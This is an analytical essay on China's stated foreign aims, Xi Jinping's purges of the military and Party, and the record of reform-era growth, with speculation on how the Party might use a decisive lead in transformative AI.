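*What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025) argues the opposite. It uses a computer-assisted analysis of 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches, drawing on the Party's main newspaper and its policy magazine. The analysis concentrates on three expressions: "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West" and "no intention to replace the United States". The paper concludes that China is a status quo power, more worried about its own stability than about expansion, and that its aims are clear, old and limited. They concern its borders, trade, and sovereignty over Hong Kong, Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang. Nearly all of these concerns go back to the Qing dynasty, and the list did not grow when the economy went from $1.2 trillion in 2000 to $17 trillion in 2023.

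A government's own newspapers may not reveal its intentions. Kang and his colleagues answer that Chinese officials teach the same message in primary schools, so it is at least what they want Chinese people to believe. *What Does China Want?*, the Pekingnology newsletter essay that reprinted their introduction, goes further and argues that such teaching constrains the government, because contradicting it later would be damaging. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, replies that leaders may not believe what they want people to believe. The Party's abrupt abandonment of class struggle after Mao also counts against the claim that its teaching constrains it. A reader commenting under the Pekingnology essay suspected that official language would look much the same whether or not China wanted hegemony, since rising empires have usually spoken of protecting trade or freeing their neighbours.

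In one of four letters collected as Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues' *Correspondence* (2026), Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall point out that Beijing usually criticizes the United States through euphemisms, which word counts miss if they search only for the country's name. In its 2025 security white paper, for instance, the government blames "some countries" for waging tariff and technology wars against China.

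The most damaging objection is that China presses its old claims harder than it used to. Denny Roy, writing in Asia Times, argues that the claims have hardly grown because they were enormous to begin with, left over from an empire that had lost its power. China now backs them with artificial islands in the South China Sea, roads and bases near the Indian border, and more military pressure on Taiwan. According to another passage in the letters, Beijing also accepts risk more readily than before. McGregor, in *The World According to Xi Jinping*, likewise finds that Xi is pursuing the Party's longstanding aims more aggressively because he now has the means.

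This evidence gives fairly thin support to the claim that China has a settled plan to lead the world, but good support to the claim that it pushes harder as it grows stronger. Scobell and He offer a plausible way to reconcile these findings. They think Beijing's ambitions abroad mostly extend its priorities at home, and that its leaders fear the United States plans to break up the country and end Party rule.

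### What the goals leave out

No official text describes the world after transformative AI, so we can only ask what the Party's existing promises would cover. The clearest is common prosperity for "all the people" of China, which has target dates, although citizens couldn't vote the Party out for missing them. Foreigners appear in the plans mainly as recipients of aid. If AI made China's economy ten times larger and Beijing gave away 1% of it each year, that aid would come to nearly $2 trillion annually, roughly ten times what rich countries now spend on foreign aid. Even a mildly generous Party could then end extreme poverty everywhere at little cost to itself, but it could also stop giving whenever a recipient displeased it.

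Xi promises in his initiatives that other countries would keep their political systems, and there is some reason to believe him. Kang and his colleagues observe that the Party presents its socialism as Chinese rather than as a model for the world. Mastro agrees that Beijing does not promote autocracy, though she thinks its behaviour makes the world safer for autocracies.

Beijing could coerce another country's government without taking away its elections or courts. If a newspaper in Manila investigated the wealth of a Chinese leader's family, for example, Beijing could threaten to cut off the AI that ran Philippine hospitals unless the government closed the paper. Roy fears that China could gain a similar veto over its neighbours' policies even without AI. The promise of non-interference also protects governments more than the people under them. A dictator who used Chinese AI to crush an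 uprising could cite the Global Security Initiative in his defence.

The Party's goals give individual people outside China almost no standing. National rejuvenation is for the "Chinese nation", which officially consists of the country's 56 recognised ethnic groups, though officials often extend it to people of Chinese descent abroad. The shared future is for all mankind, but Xi describes it as a relationship among states, and it gives a farmer in Kenya no vote and no court to complain to. She has no vote on American foreign policy either, but she might find allies in Washington who could campaign for her in public, which in Beijing would require the Party's permission.

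### Would limited aims stay limited?

In *We want to know what China wants*, published in Pearls and Irritations, Minran Liu asks those who expect Chinese domination what evidence would change their minds. Mongolia is a reasonable test. It belonged to the Qing empire, has about 3.5 million people and large mineral deposits, and could not defend itself against China. The People's Republic recognises its independence and does not ask for it back. It also does not demand the million or so square kilometres that Russia took from the Qing in the nineteenth century, although China's economy is now many times the size of Russia's. If power alone made states seek territory, one would expect Chinese officials to have at least hinted at wanting these lands. Russia's nuclear weapons may explain why they don't claim Russian territory, and perhaps partly why they don't claim Mongolia, but the restraint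 has lasted a long time.

Beijing has given up other limits on itself. In white papers in 1993 and 2000, it promised to station no troops or administrators in Taiwan after unification, but the 2022 white paper left the promise out. China also used to reject foreign military bases on principle, but it opened one in Djibouti in 2017. Both changes came after China had become stronger, though neither amounts to a plan for conquest.

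American history shows that such limits are unreliable in both directions. Hardly any Americans in 1885 wanted to govern the Philippines, but by 1899 American soldiers were fighting Filipinos to keep it. From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, yet it sent most of its army home. It also acquired allies and bases around the world, largely because it feared what the Soviet Union would do otherwise.

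Fear of that kind could matter more than ambition. If AI gave the Party a decisive advantage, the Party would keep it only until someone else built an equally strong system, which a laboratory anywhere might do. To be safe, the Party would have to know about every large collection of advanced chips on Earth and be able to shut each one down. So even if Kang and his colleagues are right that the Party wants little beyond its own security and its old borders, it might end up deciding who in Brazil or Germany may run a large data centre. An American government in the same position would feel the same pressure.

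## Xi Jinping's purges and the concentration of power in one leader

How the Party would use a decisive advantage depends partly on how many people would have to agree. After Mao Zedong died, Deng Xiaoping and his colleagues set limits meant to stop any later leader from deciding everything alone. Xi has dismantled most of them. He has also removed, or appears to have removed, more than four fifths of the top generals he has promoted since 2020.

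### The limits built after Mao

Mao led the Party until he died in 1976, aged 82. In his last decade he turned on two men he had picked to succeed him. Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, died in custody in 1969, and Lin Biao, the defence minister, died in a plane crash in 1971 while fleeing the country. In August 1980 Deng told the Politburo that part of the fault lay in a system that concentrated power in one person and let leaders keep their posts for life.

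Deng's generation responded with collective leadership. Each member of the Standing Committee ran his own field, such as the economy or the police, and the group settled the largest questions together. The 1982 state constitution limited the president, the premier and other senior state officials to two consecutive five-year terms. By 2002 the top leaders also followed an unwritten rule that anyone aged 68 or older at the time of a Party congress had to retire.

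These limits were weak from the start. The two-term rule covered the presidency, which is largely ceremonial, but never the posts of general secretary and chairman of the Central Military Commission, which carry the real power. Deng still decided the most important matters without holding the top Party post. Jiang Zemin kept the military chairmanship for two years after handing the Party to Hu Jintao in 2002, which constrained Hu, according to *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026). Only Hu handed over all three posts on schedule, to Xi in 2012 and 2013.

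### How Xi dismantled them

At the 2017 party congress, Xi promoted nobody of the right age to succeed him. The following March, the legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency by 2,958 votes to 2, with three abstentions. Officials argued that the same person should hold all three top posts and that the other two had no term limit, though limiting those two would also have made the rules consistent.

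Xi was 69 at the 2022 congress, a year past the unwritten retirement age, and took a third term as general secretary. Li Keqiang, the premier, and Wang Yang, another senior leader, were both 67 and could have stayed under the old rule but left. Zhang Youxia, a 72-year-old general, stayed and became China's top officer. Xi could now apply the age rule to some people and waive it for others. He filled the Standing Committee with allies, several of whom had worked directly under him in the provinces or in his office.

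The next Party congress will meet in the second half of 2027, when Xi will be 74. Observers widely expect him to take a fourth term, according to Associated Press' *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026) and RSIS's *What Zhang Youxia's Purge Could Mean for China's 21st Party Congress* (2026). That would keep him in charge until 2032. Manoj Kewalramani, who wrote the RSIS commentary, thinks other outcomes are possible, such as Xi naming an heir to take over in 2032, or giving up the Party post but keeping command of the army, as Jiang did.

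### The purges in numbers

Most of the early cases were against people from other leaders' networks. Courts gave life sentences to Zhou Yongkang, who had overseen the police and courts as a member of the Standing Committee; Ling Jihua, Hu's former chief aide; and Sun Zhengcai, whom many had seen as a possible successor to Xi. Lin and colleagues' count of army cases includes two retired vice chairmen of the Central Military Commission, Guo Boxiong and Xu Caihou, and two of its sitting members. Investigators accused Xu of taking huge bribes, some in return for promotions.

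The campaign also reached officials far below this level. Hürriyet Daily News' *China ruling party says ‘eliminated dangers’ after 33 expelled* (2026) quotes a senior inspector who said 7.9 million people had been punished since 2012. Most of them were minor officials, and many received only a warning.

A second and larger military purge began in 2023 with the Rocket Force, which controls China's nuclear missiles. By February 2026, a database by Lin and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, listed 36 generals and lieutenant generals who had been officially purged since 2022 and another 65 who were missing or possibly purged. It listed 41 of the 47 officers who held the top rank of general in 2022 or reached it later. Xi had promoted 35 officers to that rank from 2020 onwards, and 29 of them were on the list.

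Nearly two thirds of the database's entries are officers whom the researchers counted as possibly purged because they missed meetings they should have attended. This method produces some false alarms, such as Wang Qiang, who commanded the Central Theater and went missing but later reappeared. However, official announcements have since confirmed many of the suspected cases.

On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and of Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. Only two of the seven seats on the Central Military Commission were then still filled, by Xi and by Zhang Shengmin, the general in charge of military discipline. The Party expelled Zhang Youxia and Liu in September, as Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reported. That year a military court also gave two former defence ministers suspended death sentences, which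 usually mean life in prison, for bribery.

The Central Committee met from 26 to 29 October. According to Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), 162 full members and 117 alternates attended, a total of 279 compared with the 376 the Party named in 2022. The absences were a record, according to Kommersant's *На пленуме ЦК КПК из партии исключили 33 высокопоставленных чиновника* (2026). The committee confirmed 33 expulsions. The communiqué's Chinese text lists 16 military cases and 17 cases from the civilian inspectors, including those of a former Party secretary of Xinjiang, a former industry minister and the former head of the stock market regulator.

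The committee also promoted Zhang Shengmin, who had turned 68 in August, to the Politburo. He was the first person to join it between congresses since 1994, according to *實證「從嚴治黨」！中共五中全會閉幕 張升民增選入政治局創32年來第2例* (吳, 2026).

On 24 November inspectors announced in a two-sentence statement that they were investigating Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai, for "suspected severe violations of discipline and laws" (Xinhua, *Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation*, 2026). Chen had been president of Tsinghua University, environment minister and mayor of Beijing (Lin, *Shanghai Party Chief Chen Jining Under Investigation*, 2026). The city's other leaders immediately pledged loyalty to Beijing (AsiaOne, *Shanghai party pledges loyalty to Beijing as top official faces investigation*, 2026). Of the 24 men who joined the Politburo in 2022, Chen is the fourth to fall.

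Western reports often call Xi's purges the largest since Mao, though the army also went through a major shake-up after the Tiananmen crackdown. In CSIS's essay collection *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military*, the former CIA analyst John Culver recalls that the Party replaced six of its seven regional commanders in the three years after the crackdown and cut the Central Military Commission from ten members to four. He judges that Xi's campaign has gone further, mainly because it reached deeper into the individual services.

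### Why a ruler might prefer mediocre subordinates

The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explained in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011) why a dictator may choose loyal subordinates over able ones. An able subordinate is more dangerous because he is better at judging whether a plot against the ruler would succeed.

Suppose a ruler values another term in power at 100 points. An able security chief would add 20 points by running things well, and a mediocre one would add 5. A plotter may ask the chief to join him, and half of these plots would succeed with the chief's help. The able chief can tell which plots would succeed, and he joins those. The mediocre chief can't tell, so he always refuses, because the penalty for failure is death.

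If the chance of a plot is 10%, the able chief brings the ruler down 5% of the time. The ruler can expect 0.95 × 120 = 114 points with the able chief and 105 with the mediocre one, so he picks the able one. If the chance of a plot is 40%, the able chief brings him down 20% of the time. The ruler can then expect 0.8 × 120 = 96 points with the able chief, so he is better off with the mediocre one and his 105. With these numbers, the ruler switches when he thinks the chance of a plot is above 25%, and he may think the danger is much greater than it is.

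Xi's pursuit of loyalty has done some damage to the military. In 2024 the army began large exercises around Taiwan within four days of events that Beijing disliked. In 2025, with several of the responsible commanders gone, the army took 19 days to respond in April and 12 in December, according to Lin and colleagues. Exercises with Russia fell from 14 to 6. The delays may have had political reasons. China's total military activity in the region also rose in 2025, so the damage seems to have been mainly to the most complicated operations.

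In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik examined why the people around a dictator let him become so strong. He found that insiders carried out about two thirds of the irregular removals of dictators between 1946 and 2008, so a ruler has good reason to fear his colleagues. Their only real protection against him is the threat of a coup, but a coup is risky, and they often can't tell whether he is taking more power or just doing his job.

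In a simple example, each of a ruler's colleagues holds power worth 10 points. A revolt has a 60% chance of success. If it succeeds, each colleague ends up with all 10 points, and if it fails, he ends up with none. The ruler takes over one ministry, which leaves each colleague with 8 points. A revolt is worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6 points, so they accept the loss. The ruler is now stronger, and the chance of a successful revolt drops to 45%. When he takes something else and leaves them with 6 points each, a revolt is worth only 4.5, so they accept that too. At each step the colleagues do better by accepting the loss than by revolting, and after enough steps the ruler can dismiss any of them.

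Svolik argues that regular meetings and fixed terms can slow this concentration of power, because everyone sees at the same time when the ruler breaks the rules. They work only while his colleagues can still punish him. Xi publicly ended the presidential term limit in 2018, and two of nearly 3,000 delegates voted against the change. He must already have held most of the power it seemed to give him.

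### Why Xi keeps purging

Some analysts see the purges mainly as a sign of Xi's dominance. Saunders, in *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges*, describes an old tacit bargain in which the People's Liberation Army (PLA) stayed politically loyal to the Party and in return ran its own affairs. Even Xi had respected much of that bargain, for instance by giving each service its share of promotions. Saunders thinks the latest purge may have ended it and that Xi is at the height of his power. The Institute for the Study of War's *Xi Jinping's Military Purges Leave Him Increasingly Powerful but Isolated* (2026) describes the shrunken Central Military Commission as an extension of Xi's will.

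Others emphasise distrust, including a report carried by Deccan Herald that draws on Xi's internal speeches to the army. In 2016 he told officers that he should handle senior promotions himself, as chairman of the commission. Ten years later he had turned on most of the men he had chosen, and he warned the rest that the army must have nobody with "a divided heart toward the party". Chien-wen Kou, a Taiwanese political scientist quoted in the report, says Xi's rule is slowly entering its late stage and Xi increasingly worries about his inner circle. The 33 people expelled in October included Zhong Shaojun, Xi's former personal secretary, whom Xi had placed inside the commission's general office.

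The Party says the purges are a response to corruption. Proponents of the campaign say it produces cleaner government, and the inspector who gave the figure of 7.9 million said the Party would "rather offend thousands than let down 1.4 billion people". The corruption is certainly real. In 2014 Xi complained of training exercises so fake that soldiers carried shovels and sticks instead of guns. The large number of village and county officials punished also supports the Party's explanation, since very few of them could have been Xi's rivals.

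Thomas Christensen, a political scientist at Columbia University, calls the corruption charge against Zhang Youxia a red herring. In his CSIS essay, he argues that everyone near the top of the army had given, taken or tolerated bribes, so corruption cannot explain why Xi purged one general rather than another. This argument would be stronger if Xi had purged only five generals. The purge may have reached 41 of 47, which is about what would happen if a leader really were removing every corrupt general. But a leader who mainly wanted honest officials would probably also make them publish their assets and let reporters check, and Xi has done neither.

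The last explanation is military reform. Xi has told the army to be capable of fighting for Taiwan by 2027, and he may have judged that these generals would not meet that goal. Taylor Fravel of MIT calculates in the CSIS collection that the purge has affected about 52% of the 176 most senior posts, which he takes as a sign that Xi was dissatisfied with the army's performance. Joel Wuthnow, another contributor, expects disruption now and perhaps a stronger army later, under younger and better educated officers. The promotion of Zhang Shengmin does not fit this explanation well, because his career has been in political work and discipline and he has little operational experience.

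Xi can remove anyone, and he trusts very few people. Corruption and poor performance probably explain why the campaign began with the Rocket Force and its weapons contracts, but they explain the fall of Zhang Youxia less well. The army's newspaper accused him and Liu of having "seriously trampled on" the system that gives the chairman the last word. Christopher Johnson, a former American intelligence officer, says in the Deccan Herald report that the two men had objected when Xi wanted to make Zhang Shengmin a vice chairman. If that is right, China's most senior soldier lost his career within months of disagreeing with Xi about one appointment.

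This account of Zhang Youxia's fall may not be right. Others say that he leaked nuclear secrets to the United States (Christensen thinks this is probably false), that he argued with Xi about the 2027 deadline, or that he had simply become too powerful after his rivals fell. No outsider has seen the evidence. Chen Jining's case shows how little even full-time observers know. *Another Politburo member goes down* (Bishop 2026) reports that for weeks before the announcement, the main rumour in Beijing concerned a different Politburo member, the Party secretary of Chongqing. Bishop himself writes that he has no idea what Chen did. Outsiders can count the officials who have disappeared, but they can't see whether Xi faced real plots, how often his colleagues talk him out of things in private, or whether he has already chosen an heir.

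### One controller and his successor

The first consequence for AI is that a single person may control it. Suppose each of seven leaders, judging independently, has a 10% chance of supporting some disastrous order. If one of them rules alone, the chance that the order is issued is one in ten. If four of the seven must agree, it falls to about one in 370. But if the other six always vote with the leader, it is one in ten again. The same is true of a bold and generous order, which a committee might also block. One-man rule therefore makes both kinds of order more likely, and it makes the Party's published goals a weaker guide than the leader's own wishes.

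AI could also free Xi from depending on subordinates he distrusts. Saunders writes that Xi might try to control the army in future by promoting younger generals, strengthening the political officers and inspectors, continuing to rotate and purge the top ranks, or having the secret police watch the army. He thinks the problem may have no solution. The people who watch the generals can be corrupted too, and he suspects that this happened to Zhong Shaojun and to the admiral who kept the officers' political files. Xi can't watch everyone himself, because the attention of top leaders is the scarcest resource in any government.

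AI would give a ruler an almost unlimited capacity to monitor his officers. A system could read every officer's messages, bank records and travel bookings each night, and it would not take bribes. Culver thinks surveillance technology has probably already helped Zhang Shengmin's investigators. In the worked example, an aligned AI would be equivalent to a security chief who added 20 points and never joined a plot, so the ruler would no longer have to choose between ability and loyalty. Generals who refuse orders, as one did when told to march on Beijing in 1989, would matter much less if machines could carry out those orders instead.

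He would still have to trust the few engineers who maintained the system. An engineer who secretly changed whose orders it followed would be more dangerous to him than any general. A ruler with Xi's habits would probably watch these engineers closely and replace them often, perhaps with less able ones. That could make accidents more likely, including the loss of control that Chinese regulators say they want to prevent.

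The purges probably also make the information problem worse. Christensen worries that newly promoted generals will pass on only good news after seeing what happened to those who may have expressed doubts. Kewalramani likewise expects younger officers to defer to Xi and be somewhat less candid.

Egorov and Sonin's theory implies that a completely secure leader could stop purging and safely appoint able, independent people again. Xi's record gives little support for this, because his largest purge of the army came after he had won a third term and filled the leadership with allies. Perhaps he felt less safe than he looked. Or perhaps he purged more because nobody could stop him any longer, in which case a decisive advantage would make the purges worse.

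Xi will also die or grow too old to rule, and nobody knows who will succeed him. Naming an heir early would create a second centre of power, which is dangerous for the leader and often for the heir, as it was for Mao's heirs Liu Shaoqi and Lin Biao. But leaving the succession open makes a power struggle more likely. Saunders and Kewalramani both expect any successor to be much weaker than Xi at first, and Kewalramani suggests that Xi may have removed Zhang Youxia partly so that no powerful general could influence the choice of successor.

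When Mao died, his widow and three allies controlled much of the propaganda system and seemed to have a real chance of taking over. Within a month Hua Guofeng, Mao's last choice as successor, had them arrested with the help of a senior general and the commander of the leaders' bodyguard. Hua lost power to Deng about two years later. In a succession with powerful AI, the people able to give the system orders at the time might help decide who won, as the bodyguard commander did, and the winner might never face a rival who could displace him, as Deng displaced Hua.

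Engineers would have to decide in advance whether the AI obeys Xi personally or whoever is chairman. If it obeys the chairman, rivals will fight for the office, and the winner will control the AI. If it obeys Xi personally, his death could leave it with no controller, or with one who has stolen his credentials. Requiring several members of the Standing Committee to approve major orders would avoid both problems, but Xi has spent more than a decade removing such arrangements.

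Age is the one limit on their rule that Chinese leaders have so far been unable to remove. At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, an open microphone picked up Xi and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and long life. Xi said that, according to some predictions, people might live to 150 in this century. If advanced AI sped up medical progress enough to make that true, his succession could remain unsettled for a very long time.

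## What reform-era growth shows about the Party's rule

Deng Xiaoping set limits on one-man rule, which Xi has dismantled. He also led the economic reforms that are now the Party's best argument for its rule. In 1978, China's output per person was one-fortieth of the American level and one-tenth of Brazil's, as Zhu calculated in *Understanding China's Growth* (2012). It then grew by more than 8% a year for over three decades and caught up with Brazil's. By 2023 it had reached 30% of the American level, according to *The Neoclassical Growth of China* (Fernández-Villaverde, Ohanian and Yao, 2026).

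Poverty fell just as dramatically. The World Bank's *Lifting 800 Million People Out of Poverty* (2022) reports that over 40 years the number of Chinese people living on less than $1.90 a day fell by close to 800 million, almost three quarters of the global reduction. The bank worked on the report with China's finance ministry and a government research centre, which had an interest in the result, but few economists doubt the overall picture. By China's own poverty line, 96.2% of rural people were poor in 1980 and 0.6% in 2019 (*Rural Poverty Reduction and Economic Transformation in China*). Both lines are low, and in 2016, 24% of the population was still below the higher line the World Bank used for countries at China's income level.

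Life expectancy rose from about 68 years in 1981 to 79 in 2024. It had risen faster under Mao, from around 40 to the mid-60s, mostly through vaccination, cleaner water and basic rural health care. The market reforms therefore explain less of the Party's success in lengthening lives than of its success in raising incomes.

### How the reforms worked

Before the reforms, most peasants belonged to production teams that farmed the land together and shared the harvest. If a family in a team of 25 households grew an extra 100 kilos of grain, it kept about four. In late 1978, 18 households in Xiaogang, a village in Anhui province, secretly divided their team's land. Each family would deliver its part of the state quota and keep everything else, and the villagers promised to bring up the children of anyone who went to prison for it. Party policy forbade the arrangement, but Anhui's Party secretary,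 Wan Li, protected it, and the national leadership gradually accepted it. *Measuring the Effects of Decollectivization on China's Agricultural Growth* (Sun and Chen) reports that the share of teams that had switched to household farming rose from 1% at the end of 1979 to 98% four years later. *Rural Reforms and Agricultural Growth in China* (Lin 1992) attributes about half of the growth in farm output between 1978 and 1984 to the switch. Other economists think this is too high, because better seeds and farm research were also raising yields in those years.

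In industry, the government allowed two prices for the same product. A steel mill might have to deliver 100 tonnes under the state plan at 600 yuan a tonne, but could sell anything beyond that on the market for 1,000. If an extra tonne cost 800 yuan to make, the mill now had a reason to make it. Factories that depended on cheap steel still received their 100 tonnes at the old price, which protected them from the bankruptcy they might have faced if Beijing had freed all prices overnight. Lau, Qian and Roland showed in *Reform without Losers* that such a system can make the economy more efficient without hurting anyone, provided the state keeps enforcing the plan. Over time the market outgrew the plan, and the government phased out most of it (*Chinese Economic Reform*). The system also unintentionally enriched officials who could obtain steel at 600 yuan and resell it at 1,000. Anger at this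 helped bring protesters to Tiananmen Square in 1989.

The government also opened four special economic zones on the southern coast in 1980, of which Shenzhen is the best known. The zones had different rules on hiring, ownership, exports and foreign investment, and local leaders could shape much of the policy (*Economic Reforms and Industrial Policy in a Panel of Chinese Cities*). *The economic impact of Special Economic Zones* (Wang, 2013) compared cities that received zones early with cities that received them later. It found that the zones attracted foreign investment without driving out domestic investment and raised wages by more than the local cost of living, although later zones achieved less. *Place-Based Policies, Creation, and Agglomeration Economies* (Lu, Wang and Zhu, 2019) estimates the programme's net benefit at about $15.6 billion over three years.

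The zones were part of a wider practice of testing policies locally before adopting them nationally. *Experimentation under Hierarchy* (Heilmann 2008) describes how the centre lets local officials try things but keeps the final decision for itself. Typically a ministry publishes guidelines, provinces pick cities or counties as "experimentation points", and the ministry promotes whatever works to the rest of the country. Failed trials usually stop spreading without anyone having to announce a mistake.

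*Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) uses 19,812 government documents to trace 633 of these trials since 1980. More than 80% were in areas that were richer than average. Local governments also spent almost 5% more on the policy area during a trial, but not when the policy went national. A subsidy that worked in a rich county with an ambitious mayor could therefore work less well in a poor one. The central government did not fully correct for these differences. A policy was more likely to become national if its trial city received a windfall from land sales, which had nothing to do with the policy's merits. The Party still learned a great deal from its trials, but less than it could have if it had corrected for these biases.

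In *Bottom-Up Institutional Change and Growth in China*, Chen, Li and Zhu (2025) doubt that in many cases Beijing ran the process at all. They collected 1.8 million events from local chronicles, covering 1976 to 2005, and followed 25 major reforms from county to county. Adoption of some reforms jumped after an order from the centre, but other reforms appeared before the centre had approved them and spread gradually between similar places. The counties that pioneered these local reforms tended to be remote, far from railways and seldom visited by Standing Committee members. Faster adoption of local reforms was correlated with higher productivity, while adoption of centrally sponsored reforms was correlated mainly with higher investment. Counties that were about to grow anyway may have been keener to reform. But the pattern fits Deng's remark in 1992 that the reforms began at the grassroots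 and the leadership refined them for the country.

This is a reason to doubt that a Party with powerful AI would repeat the success of the 1980s. Xiaogang's farmers had time to bring in a harvest before their superiors had to take a position. A system that compared every county's grain deliveries, bank transfers and satellite images would have found them within weeks. Beijing might have allowed the trial anyway, but it would have had to decide before anyone knew whether the trial worked. Xi has already reduced the room for local initiative. *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China* finds that cities still experiment, but that pressure from above has made this an obligation rather than a choice.

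### Did growth win promotion?

Many economists thought that the Party had found a substitute for elections. They believed officials competed to produce growth because the most successful were promoted. Li and Zhou (2005) provided the best-known support for this theory in *Political turnover and economic performance*. Using data on the top provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995, they found that those whose provinces grew faster were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their jobs.

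Later studies mostly disagree. *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (Shih, Adolph and Liu, 2012) ranked members of the Central Committee at each congress of the reform period and found no reward for growth at any of them. Education, ties to top leaders and the revenue an official's province collected all mattered. *Meritocracy or Patronage?* (Su and Tao, 2024) reached a similar result for provincial officials between 1978 and 2020. It adds that the formal system for grading officials only took shape in the late 1990s, when China had already been growing fast for nearly 20 years, and that the system relies heavily on the opinions of colleagues and superiors.

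In *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China* (2021), Wiebe repeated the main studies that had found that city leaders were rewarded for growth. Their results disappeared when he corrected data errors or made reasonable changes to the method. He did find some evidence that county leaders, who rank below city leaders, were rewarded for growth.

The sceptics are more convincing, at least about senior posts, but officials had other reasons to want growth. After a tax reform in 1994 moved revenue to Beijing, local governments needed new businesses to pay their bills. Growth also gave city leaders more to steal. Incentives like these can lead officials to serve the public quite well, but only as long as the incentives last.

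*The Limits of Meritocracy* suggests that the Party wanted to reward ability and failed. Mayors who reported better enforcement of birth limits were more likely to be promoted, but a measure of enforcement that they could not falsify did not predict promotion. This fits a government that sincerely looks for competent people but underestimates how much they lie. AI could fix this by checking the reports. The Party would then get more of whatever it chose to reward, which might have been growth in the 1980s and might be loyalty under Xi.

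### How much credit belongs to the Party

Other East Asian economies grew about as fast as China. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues compared countries starting from the year each reached Japan's 1950 income of about $3,100 per person in today's prices, which was 1961 for Taiwan, 1972 for South Korea and 1995 for China. Almost 30 years after their respective starting years, China, Japan and Taiwan had nearly the same income, and Korea was somewhat ahead. A simple model in which a poor country gradually adopts the technology of rich ones reproduces China's path well, without any special role for the Party's policies. *China's Economic Transformation and Poverty Reduction* likewise calls the causes of China's success in reducing poverty "quite conventional".

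The Party still mattered. The model assumes that a country catches up, but most poor countries never did. To do so, China had to educate its workers, build roads and power stations, and avoid civil war. It also avoided a collapse like Russia's in the 1990s, when output fell by around 40%. Beijing's gradual reforms, which kept planned prices alongside market prices and tested policies in trial zones, probably helped. But the Party also deserves some blame for how poor China was in 1978, and China began catching up 34 years after Taiwan.

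Much of the growth came from the Party's decision to stop preventing it, and the history of Anhui shows how much that decision depended on who led the Party. In 1961, after the famine, the province's leaders let peasants farm plots by household. Harvests recovered, but Mao ended the experiment the next year. Anhui's peasants tried nearly the same thing again in 1978, when the Party still ruled but Mao was dead and the leadership in Beijing had changed.

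China compares less well with Korea and Taiwan in politics. Measured the same way, China in 2023 was at the stage Taiwan had reached in 1989 and Korea in 2000. Both had been dictatorships for most of their rapid growth, but by those years Taiwan had legalised opposition parties and Korea had elected its president freely three times. Growth did not lead the Chinese Communist Party to make similar political changes.

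The Party may also have less growth to offer in future. *Recent Productivity Trends in China* (2024) estimates that productivity, meaning output from the same labour and capital, rose by 3% a year from 1980 to 2009 and accounted for 40% of the growth in output per worker. Productivity growth has slowed notably since. Fernández-Villaverde and his colleagues expect China's income per person to settle at about 38% of the American level by 2100 if China follows the same path as its neighbours. Transformative AI would overturn that forecast, which is one reason the Party wants it.

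### Who received the gains

Nearly everyone in China became richer, but some became much richer than others. The Gini index, which runs from 0 (all incomes are equal) to 100 (one person has all the income), rose from roughly 30 in the early 1980s to 38.5 in 2016 by the World Bank's estimate. China's statisticians have published figures closer to 47, which would make China more unequal than the United States.

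The latest official figures come from the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). In 2025 the poorest fifth had an average disposable income of 10,150 yuan, or about $3.90 a day at market exchange rates. The richest fifth had 103,778 yuan, about ten times as much. City residents had 2.31 times the income of rural residents, though this gap has narrowed for years.

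Part of the gap comes from the law. Since the 1950s the household registration system, or *hukou*, has tied each person to a home district, usually their parents'. A woman who leaves a village in Henan to assemble phones in Shenzhen may work there for 20 years and still find it hard to get her daughter into a state school or to claim the benefits that locals receive. China had 301 million migrant workers in 2025, of whom 180 million had left their home areas. Many smaller cities have relaxed the rules, but the largest and richest have moved slowly. The system gave factories cheap labour and saved city governments the cost of providing for migrant workers.

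Households also receive an unusually small share of what the country produces. Output per person was 99,665 yuan in 2025, while average disposable income was 43,377 yuan and average spending was 29,476 yuan. Household consumption is around 40% of output in the national accounts, which count more kinds of spending than the household survey, compared with about 68% in the United States. Much of the rest went into factories, railways and apartment blocks. Investment on this scale made sense when China had few of these, but Fernández-Villaverde and his colleagues report that the return on capital fell sharply after 2008.

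Chinese families save a lot partly because the state provides only limited insurance. About 95% of people have basic medical insurance and 1.08 billion belong to a pension scheme, but benefits differ greatly between the two main pension schemes. A retired urban employee receives more than 3,000 yuan a month on average, while the national minimum for a retired farmer was 143 yuan a month in 2025, or about $20. Only 39 million people, fewer than 3% of the population, received the minimum living allowance for the poor.

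Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have proposed better benefits, looser registration rules and fairer taxes, which together could raise consumption by about 4% of output over five years (Observatorio Global UDLAP, *How China's Economy Can Pivot to Consumption-led Growth*). Doubling rural social spending would account for more than half of this increase (*IMF Urges China to Boost Consumption with Fiscal Push, Social Reforms*). Beijing has taken small steps in this direction, such as paying parents 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three. The IMF welcomed such steps but called them modest relative to the problem (*People's Republic of China*, 2026). China can afford more, and Xi's dislike of "welfarism" is a more likely obstacle than the money. About 180 million people draw the rural and residents' pension, and giving each of them another 1,000 yuan a month would cost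 roughly 1.5% of output.

### Would the Party share AI's wealth?

One could make a good case for optimism from this record. Incomes rose for the poor as well as the rich, and the Party spent money on people who could offer it little. In 2006 it abolished the tax on farming, which Chinese rulers had collected in some form for more than 2,000 years. Over the next few years it brought health insurance and pensions to the villages, and from 2013 it sent officials to live in the poorest villages until it declared that extreme poverty had ended.

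AI would make the Party's promise of common prosperity cheap to keep. Raising the poorest fifth to the median income would have cost about 7.3 trillion yuan in 2025, or 5% of output. In an economy ten times larger, the same sum would be 0.5% of output. A leader who cared even slightly about his citizens or his place in history might be willing to pay that.

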